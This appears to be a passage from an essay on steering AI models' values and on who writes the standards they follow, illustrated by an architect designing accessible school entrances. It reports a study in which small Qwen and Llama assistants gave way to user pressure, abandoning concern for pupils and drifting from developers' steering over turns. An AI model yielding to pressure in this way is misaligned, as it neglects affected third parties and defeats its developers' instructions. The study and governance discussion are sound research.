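Without steering, all three assistants (one Qwen model and two Llama models) leaned towards independence and concern for others. When only the user applied pressure, they tended to go along with it. Their leaning towards concern for others was the weaker of the two, and the user's pressure was enough to reverse it on average. An architect who kept stressing her own interests might similarly lead an assistant to disregard the pupils' interests.

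When the user and the steering conflicted, the side that matched the model's original leaning from training won in 39 of 48 comparisons. It made little difference whether that side was the user or the assistant, so neither the developer's instructions nor the user's wishes reliably won.

Early success often faded. In one test, the researchers told Qwen to favour independence while the user pressed for security. Its score for independence over security started at 2.1 and fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn. Changing the model's internal numbers gave steadier results in some cases, but in others the assistant began repeating itself, and in the worst cases its coherence fell from above 80 out of 100 to between 20 and 30.

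The figures may not apply to an architect using one of the strongest systems, because the study used fairly small models and simulated users, and its program for measuring values was only moderately accurate. The study still gives developers a reason to test their rules over whole conversations. Reminders didn't reliably stop the drift, so the architect may do better to write "everyone uses the same entrance" into the project's requirements and check the final drawing against it.

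### Who writes the standards

If an assistant should follow the standards of its role, someone has to write those standards, and at present it is mostly the developer. Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that Claude's constitution makes Anthropic's decision-making processes the final authority, with businesses and then users below them. A developer also has more commercial reason to please the businesses that pay for its models than to please pupils, who don't pay.

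Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on the standards. Developers have taken only small steps toward this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance in its new Spec. By Arnstein's measure this is consultation, since OpenAI decides what to do with the answers. Outsiders can also help by setting expectations for documents like the Spec. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on writing them, so they wrote their own and listed eight open problems.

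For many roles, developers could start from existing standards. Architects have professional codes, and disabled people's organisations have campaigned for decades over building rules. An assistant for architects could follow these codes and rules, which more people have had a chance to contest than any company's document. General-purpose assistants have no profession whose standards they could follow, so their developers have more discretion.

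Standards also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods fix a model's target when developers collect the ratings, while users and the world keep changing. A wheelchair ramp at the back door once seemed considerate, but many people now regard it as second-class treatment. An assistant trained on older judgments might not raise this with the architect, so developers would need to revise the standards regularly and include people who use wheelchairs in deciding what to change.
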